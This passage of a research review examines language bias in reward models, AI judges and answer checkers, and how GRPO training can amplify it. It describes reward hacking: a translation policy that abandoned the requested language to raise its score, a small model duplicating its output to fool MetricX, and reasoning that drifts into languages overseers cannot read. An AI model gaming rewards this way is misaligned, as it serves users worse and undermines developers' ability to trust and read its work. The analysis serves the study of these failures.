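Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that a model may apply a looser standard in a language when it has learned little about what good text looks like in that language. They measured uncertainty by adding up the negative log-probabilities that the underlying language model assigned to each answer's tokens, so a higher total means a less probable answer. Languages with higher totals tended to receive higher reward scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

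But the total also grows with the number of tokens. For the URM reward model, the average total was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, while the averages per token were almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Most of the difference comes from Hebrew answers being split into more tokens, so the reward model may simply favour longer token sequences. The researchers prefer the total because averaging per token hides the difficulty of an unfamiliar language that is split into more pieces. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a preference for length.

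The per-token figures are also implausible. A model that guessed at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average about 11.8, and a working model should do far better on ordinary English. An average of 33.5 suggests a calculation error.

For two AI judges, the researchers also sampled five judgements of each answer and measured how much those judgements differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement received higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. So the link between uncertainty and higher scores doesn't depend only on the token totals, though it is still a correlation.

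Uncertainty as measured by the totals also leaves much of the shift unexplained. Even with an answer's total known, adding its language improved the prediction of its score in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category. Within a single language, three of the four reward models tended to give improbable chat answers lower scores, the opposite of what the uncertainty explanation predicts. Language and uncertainty together never accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

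### Evidence that evaluators favour English

Other comparisons point the other way. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven AI judges questions with one right and one wrong answer. One answer was in English and the other in one of 14 other languages, and the instructions told the judges to ignore language. A judge with no language preference should be equally accurate whichever language the right answer is in. The researchers therefore calculated:

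**English preference = accuracy when the English answer is right − accuracy when the other answer is right**

A judge that scored 90% in the first case and 70% in the second would have an English preference of 20 points. Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always preferred English answers, M-Prometheus almost always preferred answers in the language of the question, and other judges' preferences varied by language.

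Familiarity was only part of the reason here too. M-Prometheus tended to choose the answer that was more predictable to it, but the correlation was only 0.3 to 0.4 in magnitude. After the researchers controlled for predictability, language still affected its choices, and the strongest remaining effect was a bias against Yoruba answers.

These results are compatible with the higher scores for Hindi and Greek because the judges had a different task. A judge grading a Hindi answer alone has no English version for comparison and may apply a looser standard. When given both versions, it may choose the one in the language it handles better. The same judge could show both patterns, and both studies included M-Prometheus and Aya Expanse.

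Results also depend on whether judges are given good or bad answers. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five judges grade reference answers, which the study treats as correct, in 25 languages. Every answer should have received full marks, so a judge could err only by being too harsh. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite this study among several in which judges gave lower scores to low-resource languages. If judges are worse at telling good answers from bad ones in those languages, correct answers would score too low and bad ones too high, which would explain both findings.

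Fu and Liu report low agreement across languages, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But kappa can be low even when verdicts rarely differ, if nearly all of them are the same. On one set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o was more seriously inconsistent on mathematics questions, where its verdicts matched about 80% of the time.

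Few researchers check for such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. It found that most relied on a single judge and tended to trust it too much.

### A dialect that scores lower

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English. They converted 1,843 RewardBench items from mainstream English using rules that changed the grammar and adjusted the spelling to reflect pronunciation. Accuracy was about four percentage points lower on average for the converted text, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

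Some of the errors affected safety. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but it reversed that ranking when the same prompt and answers were in African American Language.

All 17 models also gave the converted answers lower scores than the originals. Raters gave text converted with the pronunciation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so odd spelling may partly explain the lower scores. On 2,365 pairs based on text that people had written or spoken, six models scored African American Language lower, nine scored it higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts and came mostly from social media, unlike the text reward models usually score. The evidence for a general bias against the dialect is therefore weaker than the results on converted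 text suggest.

The reward model BTRM-Qwen2 appears in both this study and the one on lower-resource languages. It scored Hindi translations of bad answers higher than the English originals, but scored African American Language lower than mainstream English, in both the converted and the human text. Unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain both results. The model may treat a dialect as badly written English but judge Hindi by a separate, looser standard.

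When a prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored the mainstream English answer higher than the answer in the prompt's dialect. This comparison is especially relevant to reinforcement learning because GRPO also compares the scores of different answers to the same prompt. Zhou, Resck and colleagues always changed the language of the prompt and answer together, so their results are evidence of a problem for filters but don't show that a policy could raise its score by answering an English prompt in Hindi.

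Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, had reward models score the same answers in ten languages while keeping each prompt in its original language. Some models scored much more consistently across languages than others, and those that did better on the paper's cultural benchmark were generally more consistent. Two of the models they discuss favoured English. The test used 100 questions per language. These were about cultural knowledge, so the results may differ for mathematics or safety.

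| Study | What the evaluator sees | What changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Resck and colleagues | One worse answer | Language of prompt and answer | Higher scores in lower-resource languages |
| Fu and Liu | One correct answer | Language of question and answer | Least consistent in low-resource languages |
| Zhou, Luo and colleagues | A right and a wrong answer | Which answer is in English | Most judges favour English |
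| Mire and colleagues | One answer | Dialect of the answer | Converted dialect scores lower, human text mixed |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | One answer | Language of the answer only | Varies by reward model |

Whether a reward model favours English or lower-resource languages thus depends on the task, the quality of the answers and the model itself. Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to the effects of training with a reward model. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained policies with 17 different reward models, accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results on cultural tasks.

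### Answer checkers that reject correct answers

An answer checker, which only has to decide whether a final answer is correct, can treat languages differently if the model formats its answers differently in each. This can happen even when the answer is a number such as 18, which is the same in Japanese and English. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) studied this in English, Japanese and Chinese. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning training with an answer checker.

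They compared two checkers. The first accepts an answer only if it exactly matches the reference. The second, which served as the standard of correctness, first converts different ways of writing a number into a common form. A false negative is a correct answer that the first checker rejects. For each language l, the false negative rate is:

**FNR(l) = correct answers rejected in l / all correct answers in l**

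Verifier language bias is the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest rates:

**VLB = highest FNR − lowest FNR**

The researchers gave three models 80 school mathematics problems in each language and sampled eight answers per problem. The table gives each model's false negative rates as percentages and the bias in percentage points.

| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
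| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 14.3 | 11.1 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2 | 64.2 | 7.3 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 25.8 |

Qwen3-8B gave 480 correct answers out of 640 (75%) on the Japanese problems, but the exact-match checker rejected 308 of the correct answers. In 307 of those 308 cases, the model had put the number in angle brackets. The checker never accepted a wrong answer from any of the models.

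The checker doesn't consistently favor one language. It rejected more of the other two models' correct answers in English than in either other language, mainly because those models added markdown or mathematical formatting to their English answers. When the researchers applied the same set of formats to answers in all three languages, exact matching made errors about 71% of the time in each. The bias comes from a strict rule combined with how a model formats its answers, so a developer can't predict it by testing the checker alone.

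Exact matching is also stricter than many real checkers, and the researchers chose it to make the problem visible. Stripping everything except the number would have recovered 95% of the Japanese answers that exact matching rejected. But more tolerant checkers can also fail on formatting. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that reliability differs by 41 points across widely used checkers, mostly because they handle spaces differently.

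The other fix is to change how the model writes its answers. In a second test, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou asked Qwen3-8B to give the final answer as a plain number, using 20 new problems in each language and four answers per problem. The new prompt alone produced most of the improvement, reducing the bias in false negative rates to 1.8 points. Fine-tuning the model on the plain format then reduced it to zero.

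After fine-tuning on formatting, the model still solved more problems in English (87.5%) than in Japanese (72.5%). The researchers call this 15-point gap unchanged, but they are comparing it with the gap for another trained model. Without training, the gap was 21 points. The test was too small to show whether training on formatting narrowed it.

### What happened in training

False negatives can distort GRPO even when all the answers in a group are in the same language. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a Japanese problem. Two are correct and plain, four are correct but in brackets, and two are wrong. Exact matching gives the two plain correct answers a reward of 1 and the other six 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the plain correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7. The bracketed correct answers get about −0.6, the same as the wrong ones.

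Training on this group would make sound reasoning less likely whenever it ends in brackets. It would also favour plain answers, so the model might learn to drop the brackets and the problem would shrink. If all the correct answers had brackets, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou saw this loss of signal in one single-language run with Qwen3-4B, where rewards didn't vary within groups at any of the five logged steps. Rewards can also be constant because a checker accepts every answer.

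In another run, GRPO training raised accuracy from 64.7% to 73.5%, but the bias also rose, from 0.417 to 0.500. Bias here is the gap between languages in the share of all answers that received the wrong reward, not in the false negative rate. The researchers conclude that a model can become more accurate without the bias shrinking.

The evaluation used only 17 prompts, with four answers to each, so each model gave 68 answers. Of these, 44 were correct before training and 50 after. The reported rates imply five prompts in English and six in each of the other languages, so the languages can't have had exactly the same problems. If the best language had no reward errors in either evaluation, the rise in bias would be only two more wrongly rejected answers out of 24.

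Those two extra rejections could be a side effect of the model getting better at mathematics, since a checker can wrongly reject only correct answers. If the worst language was Japanese, where correct answers rose from 18 to 21, wrongful rejections would have risen from 10 to 12, and the false negative rate would have barely changed, from 56% to 57%. The run is an example of accuracy improving while a checker's errors persist, but it is too small to show that training made the bias worse.

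## Can reinforcement learning exploit a language that the reward misjudges?

Under GRPO, a bonus for one language matters only when a group contains answers in more than one language. To work out when a policy can exploit such a bonus, treat the reward for answer i as its quality plus a bonus for its language:

**rᵢ = qᵢ + b × sᵢ**

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer is in the overrated language and 0 if it is not, and b is the size of the bonus. If p is the share of the group's answers in the overrated language, an answer's reward minus the group's mean is:

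**rᵢ − mean(r) = (qᵢ − mean(q)) + b × (sᵢ − p)**

The last term is zero when every answer in the group is in the same language. When the group contains both languages, the term is positive for answers in the overrated language and negative for the rest.

In a hypothetical group of eight equally good answers to an English question, six are in English and get a reward of 3.0 each, and two are in Hindi and get 3.5 each. The mean reward is 3.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so each Hindi answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each English answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training therefore makes the Hindi answers more likely.

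The size of the bonus makes no difference here. When quality is equal, the standard deviation is b × √(p(1 − p)), so b disappears in the division:

**A(overrated) = √((1 − p)/p)  A(other) = −√(p/(1 − p))**

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) states that when a group contains only two reward values, the advantages depend only on the share of answers that get each value. The table applies the two formulas to groups of eight answers. The last column is the sum of the advantages of all the answers in the overrated language.

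| Answers in the overrated language | Advantage of each | Advantage of each other answer | Total for the overrated language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The total is largest when the group is evenly split, so switching should spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the other language disappears.

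Researchers have described the same amplification outside language. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes it in an AI agent that fails every attempt in a group, so that a tiny extra reward is the only difference between the attempts. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes it in image generation, where a reward model gives similar images nearly identical scores and the division turns trivial differences into large advantages.

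### Differences in quality weaken a small bonus

The size of the bonus matters when answers differ in quality, as real answers do. Suppose that, in each language, half of the answers are one point better than average and half are one point worse. If two of eight answers are in Hindi and get a bonus of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 1.02. The Hindi answers then have an average advantage of +0.37 and the English ones −0.12. With a bonus of 0.05, these averages shrink to about +0.04 and −0.01.

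Quality then matters more than language. With the larger bonus, the better Hindi answer gets +1.34 and the worse one −0.61, while the better English answers get +0.86 and the worse ones −1.10. Training still discourages a bad Hindi answer, but less than an equally bad English one. A small language bonus should therefore have the most influence on easy prompts, where the answers are all about equally good.

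The average quality of a policy's writing can also differ between languages. Switching to a weaker language increases the reward if the bonus for that language is larger than the loss in quality. Switching can also increase the reward without a bonus, if the policy writes better in the other language and the reward doesn't depend on which language the user asked for.

The reward models that overrated bad answers in Hindi and Greek may have been worse at telling good answers from bad ones in those languages, rather than giving every answer a fixed bonus. In the earlier invented example, good and bad answers scored 8 and 2 in English but 6 and 4 in the other language, say Hindi. If a share g of the policy's answers is good in both languages, the average score is 2 + 6g in English and 4 + 2g in Hindi, so Hindi scores higher only when g is below one half. A weak policy, or a strong one on hard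 prompts, would gain by switching to Hindi, while a policy that usually answers well would gain by switching to English. With a fixed bonus for Hindi, both would gain by switching to Hindi.

### How a rare switch can spread

If a user can read only English, a policy that always answers in Hindi could earn a higher reward than one that always answers in English while serving the user worse. That makes the reward hackable as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the term. But the policy won't learn this exploit if it never writes a Hindi answer during training.

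The model doesn't have to write many Hindi answers for training to reinforce a reward that overrates them. If each answer has a 1% chance of being in Hindi, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. A training step with 100 prompts would include about eight such groups. Nearly all of them would contain exactly one Hindi answer, which would get an advantage of +2.65 if all eight answers were equal in quality. At a 0.01% chance per answer, only about one group in 1,250 would contain a Hindi answer.

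The penalty for drifting from a reference model limits how far a switch can spread. The standard objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues write it, is the average reward minus β times the drift. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the odds of the overrated language by e^(b/β), where b is the bonus that language receives. With β = 0.05 and Hindi starting at 1%, a bonus of 0.5 would raise its share to 99.6%, but a bonus of 0.05 would raise it to only 2.7%. The penalty can therefore limit the effect of a small bonus. GRPO's division weakens this protection because it enlarges small differences in reward before the penalty can offset them.

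Some training methods deliberately mix languages within a group of answers. In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) have the policy answer each question in several languages and learn from the relative quality of the answers. They report better multilingual performance, so comparing languages isn't harmful in itself. But if the scorer favors one language, that bias no longer cancels out as it would if all the answers were in the same language.

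Zhou, Jiang and Zhou also mixed languages within groups, to restore the training signal that their single-language run had lacked. The rewards then varied in five of ten training steps. Exact matching rejected Qwen3-8B's correct answers more often in Japanese than in English. At those rejection rates, the same mathematics would earn an average of about 0.52 more in English, on a reward from 0 to 1. The researchers did not measure whether the model changed the language it wrote in.

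### A translator that stopped using the requested language

The clearest experiment comes from machine translation, where writing in the wrong language is a failure. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve translation into low-resource languages without human translations to learn from. They trained with GRPO, using eight outputs per prompt, and took the reward from MetricX, a model that can estimate translation quality from the source sentence and the translation alone. Its scores run from −25 to 0, with 0 the best.

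The researchers started from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model built to translate between about 100 languages. Training it on the MetricX score alone raised the share of translations in the wrong language from 7.67% to 92.43%. The spBLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 15.7 to 1.5 for translations from seven test languages.

MetricX gives high scores to fluent text with the right meaning, whatever its language. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a Spanish translation of an English sentence about drug-resistant tuberculosis. A Portuguese translation scores −1.85, while a Spanish one with invented details about treatment scores −3.11. In another, the prompt asks for a Chinese translation of an English source. An English paraphrase scores −0.66, a Japanese translation −3.59 and a padded Chinese translation −3.70. The examples don't include the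 score of a good translation in the requested language, so they don't show that text in the wrong language outscores a correct translation.

Differences in quality probably pushed the policy towards a particular language, because a scorer that ignored language completely would not do so by itself. The researchers chose language pairs that the model translated poorly, with spBLEU scores between 1 and 20. For such a pair, the model can probably write a better sentence in a language it knows well than in the requested one, and MetricX scores the better sentence higher. In terms of the formula, the reward doesn't need a bonus for any language to produce this result, as long as it has no large penalty for using the wrong one.

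The policy also had plenty of switches to learn from. If the initial 7.67% rate of wrong-language outputs had been the same for every prompt, about 47% of groups would have contained at least one. But the switches were probably concentrated in weaker languages. For example, when the requested language was Swahili, about 17% of outputs were in another language.

The paper does not break the 92.43% down by language. Liu and colleagues write that training on such scores can lead a model to copy the source sentence, and a language identifier would count those copies as wrong-language output. The average output also shrank from 83 tokens to 40, while human translations averaged 62. That would fit a switch to English, which tokenizers split into relatively few pieces, but also translations that omit content. The experiment therefore shows that the policy abandoned the requested language, but not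 whether it mostly translated into another language or stopped translating.

### Other exploits and two corrections

Switching language was one of several ways to get a high score without translating well. Liu and colleagues also found outputs that paraphrased the source in its own language, added content or left content out.

MetricX can also grade a translation against a human reference, which it receives as extra text after the translation. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to exploit this by writing its translation twice, so that MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first. It did this in 100% of cases, but the larger models did not.

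The researchers' full method, WALAR, adds two corrections. The first is a language check. A language identifier called GlotLID examines each output, and any output in the wrong language gets −25:

**r = −25 if the language is wrong; otherwise r = MetricX score + 20 × word alignment**

The second correction, word alignment, measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A separate model links words with similar meanings. Precision is the number of links divided by the number of words in the translation, and recall is the number of links divided by the number of words in the source. The alignment score combines the two:

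**word alignment = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Suppose a ten-word sentence has a ten-word translation in which every word has a match. The alignment score is 1, which adds 20 points to the reward. If the translation also contains ten invented words, precision drops to 0.5 and the reward gains only 13.3 points. If the translation instead has only five words and covers half of the source, recall drops to 0.5 and the gain is also 13.3 points.

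Word alignment created a new exploit. A word copied from the source matches itself perfectly, so the score encourages code-mixed translations. GlotLID alone did not reliably detect these in early tests, so the researchers added MaskLID, which finds stretches of text in a second language, and removed those stretches before calculating the alignment. In the ten-word example, three copied words would be removed, and the remaining seven would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, adding 16.5 points instead of 20. Mixing lowers the reward, but it doesn't trigger the −25 as long as GlotLID recognizes the rest as the requested language.

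The table shows how each correction changed the results. The last column is a quality score from another model, xCOMET, with any output in the wrong language given the minimum score. This column and the spBLEU column cover translations from the seven test languages.

| Training reward | Wrong language (%) | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67 | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
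| MetricX | 92.43 | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96 | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44 | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The wrong-language rate alone does not explain an average as low as 0.01. If 7.6% of the outputs had been ordinary translations in the right language, the average would have been about 5. Either those outputs also scored near zero, or the two figures come from different sets of translations.

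The language check almost eliminated switching, but the model's spBLEU was still lower than the original model's. The researchers attribute this to added content. Average length is weak evidence for this explanation, because the original model's outputs were even longer. But adding word alignment brought the length close to that of human translations and raised spBLEU above its starting point, which suggests that poor coverage was the problem.

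The weight on word alignment also matters. On validation data, spBLEU was 12.9 with a weight of 0, 18.3 with 5, 19.7 with 20 and 16.7 with 25. Between 0 and 20, the MetricX score got worse while spBLEU improved. This suggests that MetricX had become an unreliable measure once the policy was training on it, so the researchers chose the weight by spBLEU.

The language rates have a similar weakness, since GlotLID was part of the reward and also measured the results. It is poor at detecting code-mixing, so the 4.44% is weak evidence of how often the final model mixes languages. However, human judgements support the overall improvement. Native speakers preferred the WALAR translation to the original model's in 42% of comparisons from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and rated the two equal in 34%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%.

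### Making language a condition or a bonus

WALAR gives a translation −25 if it detects the wrong language. That is also the worst possible score for a translation in the right language, so a detected switch can never outscore one. But in GRPO, a very large penalty can leave the policy with a strong incentive to use the right language and little incentive to translate well. Suppose that seven translations score between 8 and 12, with a mean of 10, and an eighth gets −25 for being in the wrong language. The low score lowers the group's mean so much that even the worst of the seven gets an advantage of about +0.2. Without the eighth output, that translation's advantage would have been about −1.7.

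Raising the penalty wouldn't strengthen the training signal much either. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that in a group of K answers no advantage can fall below −(K − 1)/√K, however low the reward. For eight answers, that limit is −2.47. The worked examples divide by K instead of K − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which makes the limit −2.65, and the −25 penalty already gives an advantage of about −2.6. The side effect should fade as wrong-language outputs become rare.

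Another option is to add points for using the right language. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their main reward compares the meaning of an output with that of a reference text, using a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Because that model handles several languages, a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese can score well. The researchers therefore added a script check, which gives 1 to outputs that stick to one language and 0 to mixed ones:

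**R = 1.5 × similarity + 1.0 × script check**

The check is described as a hard constraint, but the formula only adds a bonus for passing it. A mixed output with a perfect similarity of 1 gets 1.5, the same as an unmixed output with a similarity of only 0.33. The policy can therefore get a higher reward by mixing languages, but only when the mixed output is much closer in meaning. A script check also can't distinguish languages that share a script, so it would miss the Portuguese translation in the WALAR example.

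The researchers tested four combinations of rewards on translation. Two combined similarity with BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference, and differed only in whether they included the check. Average similarity was 0.56 before reinforcement learning, 0.62 after training with the check, and 0.23 after training without it. The researchers write that the model frequently mixed Tibetan and Chinese without the check, but they give no rate. They didn't test similarity as the only reward.

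It is also unclear whether the run without the check was reward hacking. If the test used the same similarity model as the reward, which seems likely, the policy ended up much worse on a score it was trained to maximize, and a successful exploit should have kept that score high. The mixed outputs may have started as an exploit and ended in a collapse, but we can't tell from the final scores.

Rewarding a model for using the right language can create a new exploit, because the model can earn that reward without solving the task. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), a model got credit for using the target language even when its answer was wrong. Wrong answers ended up receiving between 44% and 82% of all the reward. Their language quality rose to nearly 100% while accuracy stayed low. A later phase gave the credit only for correct answers. WALAR doesn't have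 this weakness, since writing in the right language only avoids a penalty.

### A falling reward in cultural training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who found language biases in reward models, also describe a case of reward hacking in multilingual training. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, to respond more appropriately to questions about different cultures, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. The reward rose until about step 100 of 250 and then fell sharply. The reward on separate validation prompts also fell. Entropy, a measure of the randomness of the policy's outputs, dropped at first but rose steadily from about step 50.

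The researchers interpret the falling reward and rising entropy as a classic sign of reward hacking. In their account, the policy learned the task, was then rewarded for simple or random answers too, and finally lost what it had learned.

The curves don't fit that account well. If the judge had given random answers high scores, the training reward should have stayed high, but it fell. A fall in both rewards with rising entropy looks more like unstable training, which a noisy judge or poorly chosen settings could cause. A better test would compare the judge's scores with human ratings of the same answers during training, and look for a period when the scores rose and the ratings fell.

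The researchers don't report which languages the policy wrote in, so the run provides no evidence of language switching either. Rising entropy would be consistent with more language mixing, but many other changes would also make outputs more random.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that switching is a common exploit. According to the researchers, reward models give lower scores to answers in a different language from the prompt, because their training data nearly always pair prompts and answers in the same language. For such a reward model, b is negative for any switch, and GRPO would discourage switching. This would make WALAR's result less likely to recur in ordinary chatbot training, where the reward model is given the prompt and favors answers in the same language.

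The mismatch penalty may not be universal, though. Some of the paper's reward models favoured English when the prompt was in another language. The reward models tested on African American Language also preferred mainstream English answers to prompts in the dialect, so a policy training on one of them could earn more reward by drifting away from its users' dialect.

### Could safety training have the same effect?

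A limited search of papers since June 2025 found no experiment in which safety or preference training made a policy switch language to gain reward. The idea that such training could do so is inferred from reward models' uneven scores across languages, how GRPO treats mixed groups, and the translation result.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes the closest experiment. Researchers fine-tuned a model to follow one of two behaviours, reasoning in English for one and in Chinese for the other. They then used GRPO to reward correct final answers on one type of prompt. The model moved towards Chinese reasoning on those prompts and also on a second type that the training never rewarded. This shows that a language can spread because it accompanies a behaviour that earns reward. It isn't a case of a reward that misjudges a language, because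 the reward did not depend on language.

Even if safety training caused language switching, it would not necessarily make the policy more harmful. Suppose a safety reward model gives a refusal 4 points and a harmful answer −4 in English, and adds 2 points to any response in Hindi.

| Response to a harmful request | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4 | 6 |
| Harmful answer | −4 | −2 |

The highest-scoring response is a refusal in Hindi. A policy that found this exploit would answer English speakers in the wrong language, but it would still refuse. The Hindi bonus could reinforce harmful answers only in groups without refusals. For example, if a policy gave seven harmful answers in English and one in Hindi, the Hindi answer would get an advantage of +2.65 and become more likely. Any refusal in the group would score higher than all the harmful answers.

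Harmful answers would consistently outscore refusals only if the reward model ranked them above refusals in the overrated language, or if the bonus exceeded the eight-point gap between a harmful answer and an English refusal. Skywork's Llama-based reward model made more ranking errors on safety pairs in Ukrainian than in English, although not all of those pairs involve harmful answers. Such an error could also do damage without any language switching. If a user makes a harmful request in Ukrainian and all eight answers are in Ukrainian, the language bonus cancels out, but GRPO would still reinforce harmful answers that the reward model ranks above refusals.

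## Is language mixing in a model's reasoning a form of reward hacking?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. An answer checker usually grades only that answer, so the reasoning can be in any language, or in several, without changing the reward.

Language can still affect the reward indirectly, because a model may make fewer mistakes in one language than in another. Suppose a model attempts a Ukrainian problem eight times, reasoning in Ukrainian four times and in English four times. It gets one correct answer when reasoning in Ukrainian and three when reasoning in English. Under GRPO, every correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, whatever the language. The attempts in English therefore average +0.5 and those in Ukrainian −0.5, so training makes English reasoning more likely.

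The checker in this example grades every answer correctly, whereas the translation reward gave high scores to text in the wrong language. The drift to English therefore counts as reward hacking only if the developer wanted something besides a correct answer.

### How far the language drifts

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls this drift cross-lingual collapse. The researchers trained three small models with GRPO on school mathematics problems in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, with no reward for language. The table shows five of the 15 runs. The last two columns give the share of words in the problem's language.

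| Model and language | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Words before (%) | Words after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8 | 70.9 | 82.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thai | 58.3 | 74.6 | 94.2 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8 | 39.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6 | 68.3 | 87.2 | 8.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, Japanese | 7.2 | 52.6 | 86.2 | 2.3 |

In seven of the 15 runs, the share of words in the problem's language fell below 15%. Accuracy rose by at least 17 points in each of those runs and by no more than about 16 points in any of the others. In the Ukrainian run, Llama switched to English and its accuracy jumped within the same 150 training steps. But it improved almost as much in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai, so a model doesn't always have to switch to English to improve.

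Training on harder problems can trigger language switching. After 2,000 training steps on school problems in Korean, Qwen still wrote 94% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on a harder test rose from 27% to 47%, though some of that gain probably came from practising on harder problems.

In these runs the models switched almost entirely to English, so someone who reads English can follow their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained only with rule-based rewards, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, which that reader may not be able to follow.

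### Rewarding a single language

To reduce mixing in its next model, DeepSeek-AI added a language consistency reward. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as:

**language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning**

Reasoning with 90 English words and 10 Chinese ones would score 0.9 if the target language is English. DeepSeek-AI added this score directly to the rest of the reward and tested its effect on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually fell during training without the language reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek-AI accepted that loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

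In early experiments for its first reasoning model, Mistral saw outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. *Magistral* (2025) describes these outputs as coherent but undesirable for users. Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into six other languages and ran a language classifier on the problem, the reasoning and the answer. A response got an extra reward of 0.1 if all three were in the same language, compared with 1.0 for being correct and well formed. Mistral reports that mixing became minimal and that reasoning performance held up.

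NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) penalizes language mixing during training with a reward model. The reward model scores only the text after the reasoning, so it can't detect a change of language in the reasoning itself. If the prompt is entirely in English and the response or its reasoning contains any non-English tokens, the reward drops to 10 points below the lowest score in the batch. The rule doesn't apply when a Hindi prompt gets English reasoning. As described, it would also penalize a correct answer to "How do you say good morning in French?"

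Other developers make the reward conditional on language. In *R3S* (2026), a correct answer earns the full reward only if both the reasoning and the answer are in the target language. In *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a model called M-Thinker gets a reward of −1 whenever a language detector finds another language. The table compares the rewards for well-formed responses.

| Design | Correct answer, right language | Correct answer, wrong language | Wrong answer, right language |
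|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| R3S | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| M-Thinker | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 |

Magistral rewards a correct answer in the wrong language much more than an incorrect answer in the right language, while R3S and M-Thinker do the opposite.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a small bonus like Mistral's, giving 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. With these weights, switching to English raises the average reward if it makes the model more than 11 percentage points more accurate (0.1 / 0.9). After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never kept to the language of the question in any of the five training languages (French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai). A 7-billion-parameter model did so more than 90% of the time in four of the languages, but never in Korean.

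The 7-billion-parameter model had kept to Korean in only 0.6% of its responses before reinforcement learning, which probably left too few examples for the bonus to reinforce. About half of the smaller model's responses were consistently in French before training, so a lack of examples doesn't explain its result in that language. The accuracy it gained by using English may have outweighed the bonus. The 11-point threshold is only a rough guide, because the larger model kept to Japanese even though it ended up 19 points less accurate than a version trained only for correct answers.

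### Harmless, useful or a loss of readability?

Mixing languages in the reasoning may be a harmless by-product of training if the user sees only the final answer. Some researchers even consider it a useful way to reason. Others object that people can no longer read the reasoning, even when the answer is correct.

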